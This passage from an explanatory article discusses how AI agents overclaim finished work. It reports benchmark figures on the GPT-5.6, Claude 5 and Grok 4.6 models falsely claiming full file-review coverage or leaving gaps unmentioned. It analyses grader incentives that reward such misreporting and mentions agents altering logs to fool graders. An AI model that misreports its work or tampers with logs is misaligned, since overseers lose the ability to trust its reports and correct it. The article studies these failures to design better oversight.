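This training works only on questions with known answers, because the grader needs to know which claims are true. It also improves only the confidence figures that the grader scores. If the grader checks just the final answer, subagent A might learn to give a reliable figure for "the database supports encrypted backups" but still give an unreliable one for the claim that every edition includes the feature. Accurate figures may not improve decisions much, since they added almost nothing to the discussions that Zhu and colleagues tested.

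### Why did GPT-5.6 still hide its gaps?

Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after it had started rewarding admissions. The models left files untouched in 219 reviews, and 205 of their reports on these reviews (93.6%) were misleading. Breaking the misleading reports down by type gives a more detailed picture:

| Models | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
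|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 219 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 6.4% |
| Three Claude 5 models | 189 | 65.1% | 7.9% | 27.0% |

The GPT-5.6 models made fewer false claims than the Claude models but left gaps unmentioned far more often. This pattern could come from training that punishes false statements more reliably than omissions, or from many other differences between the two companies' models and software. Grok 4.6, from a third company, left gaps unmentioned even more often than the GPT-5.6 models, in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews.

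The 93.6% doesn't show that OpenAI's measure had no effect, because nobody tested the same models without it, and they might have made more false claims. The measure rewarded admissions on impossible tasks, while every review in OverclaimBench was possible, so it could have worked as intended on impossible tasks without carrying over to these reviews. The percentage also covers only incomplete reviews, so it wouldn't reflect any benefit from models finishing more reviews. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, one with the reward for admissions and one without, and give both the same reviews.

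The result does show that GPT-5.6 rarely disclosed gaps in these reviews, whatever its training had achieved elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction at the end of training can solve the problem, because they think the pressure to appear finished is present throughout the process. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained
 to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the wider misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

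### What should the grader see?

Suppose a grader catches a false claim of completion with probability q and gives it 0. An undetected false claim earns 1, finishing the work earns 1 − c after its cost, and an honest admission earns r. The subagent does best by finishing when it can, and by admitting a gap when it can't, if

1 − q < r < 1 − c

A grader that sees only the report cannot catch a false claim that the work is finished, so q, the chance of catching one, is 0. The reward for admitting a gap, r, would then have to be above 1, and admitting a gap would earn more than finishing the work. No value of r can make admission better than a false claim and also keep finishing better than admission. If the grader uses the log to catch 90% of false claims, and the effort of finishing subtracts 0.1 from its reward, any r between 0.1 and 0.9 does both.

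Smyth and colleagues also separate what a grader can inspect from how finely it assigns credit. A grader can read the whole log and still give one score for the entire run. Suppose a subagent finds the right answer and falsely claims to have read every file. Giving the run a score of 1 for the right answer also reinforces the false claim.

| What the grader sees and scores | What a subagent may learn |
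|---|---|
| The report, with one score | To write a report that looks complete |
| The full log, with one score for the result | To get the right result, however it describes its work |
| The full log, with a separate score for the report's accuracy | To describe its work as the log shows it |

A grader with access to the log may still use it poorly. The models that Advani used to judge agents' runs were often swayed by a confident ending. A program can check coverage by comparing the report's claims with the tool calls. Training on that check could still teach a subagent to open every file and read one line of each, so the score should also depend on how much text the subagent saw and whether it found planted defects.

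If a grader reads subagents' logs, the subagents may also learn to alter them, as agents tried to do in the attack on Hugging Face. The grader therefore needs copies that the subagents can't write to.

These predictions are inferred from the incentives, since Smyth and colleagues evaluated finished models and didn't train any. A developer could test them by training models on file reviews like those in OverclaimBench, where a program can identify exactly which files an agent left untouched. The lead agent should be scored separately. If a subagent reports that it skipped 40 files and the lead agent omits this from the final answer, the grader should reward the subagent for its report and penalise the lead agent for the omission.
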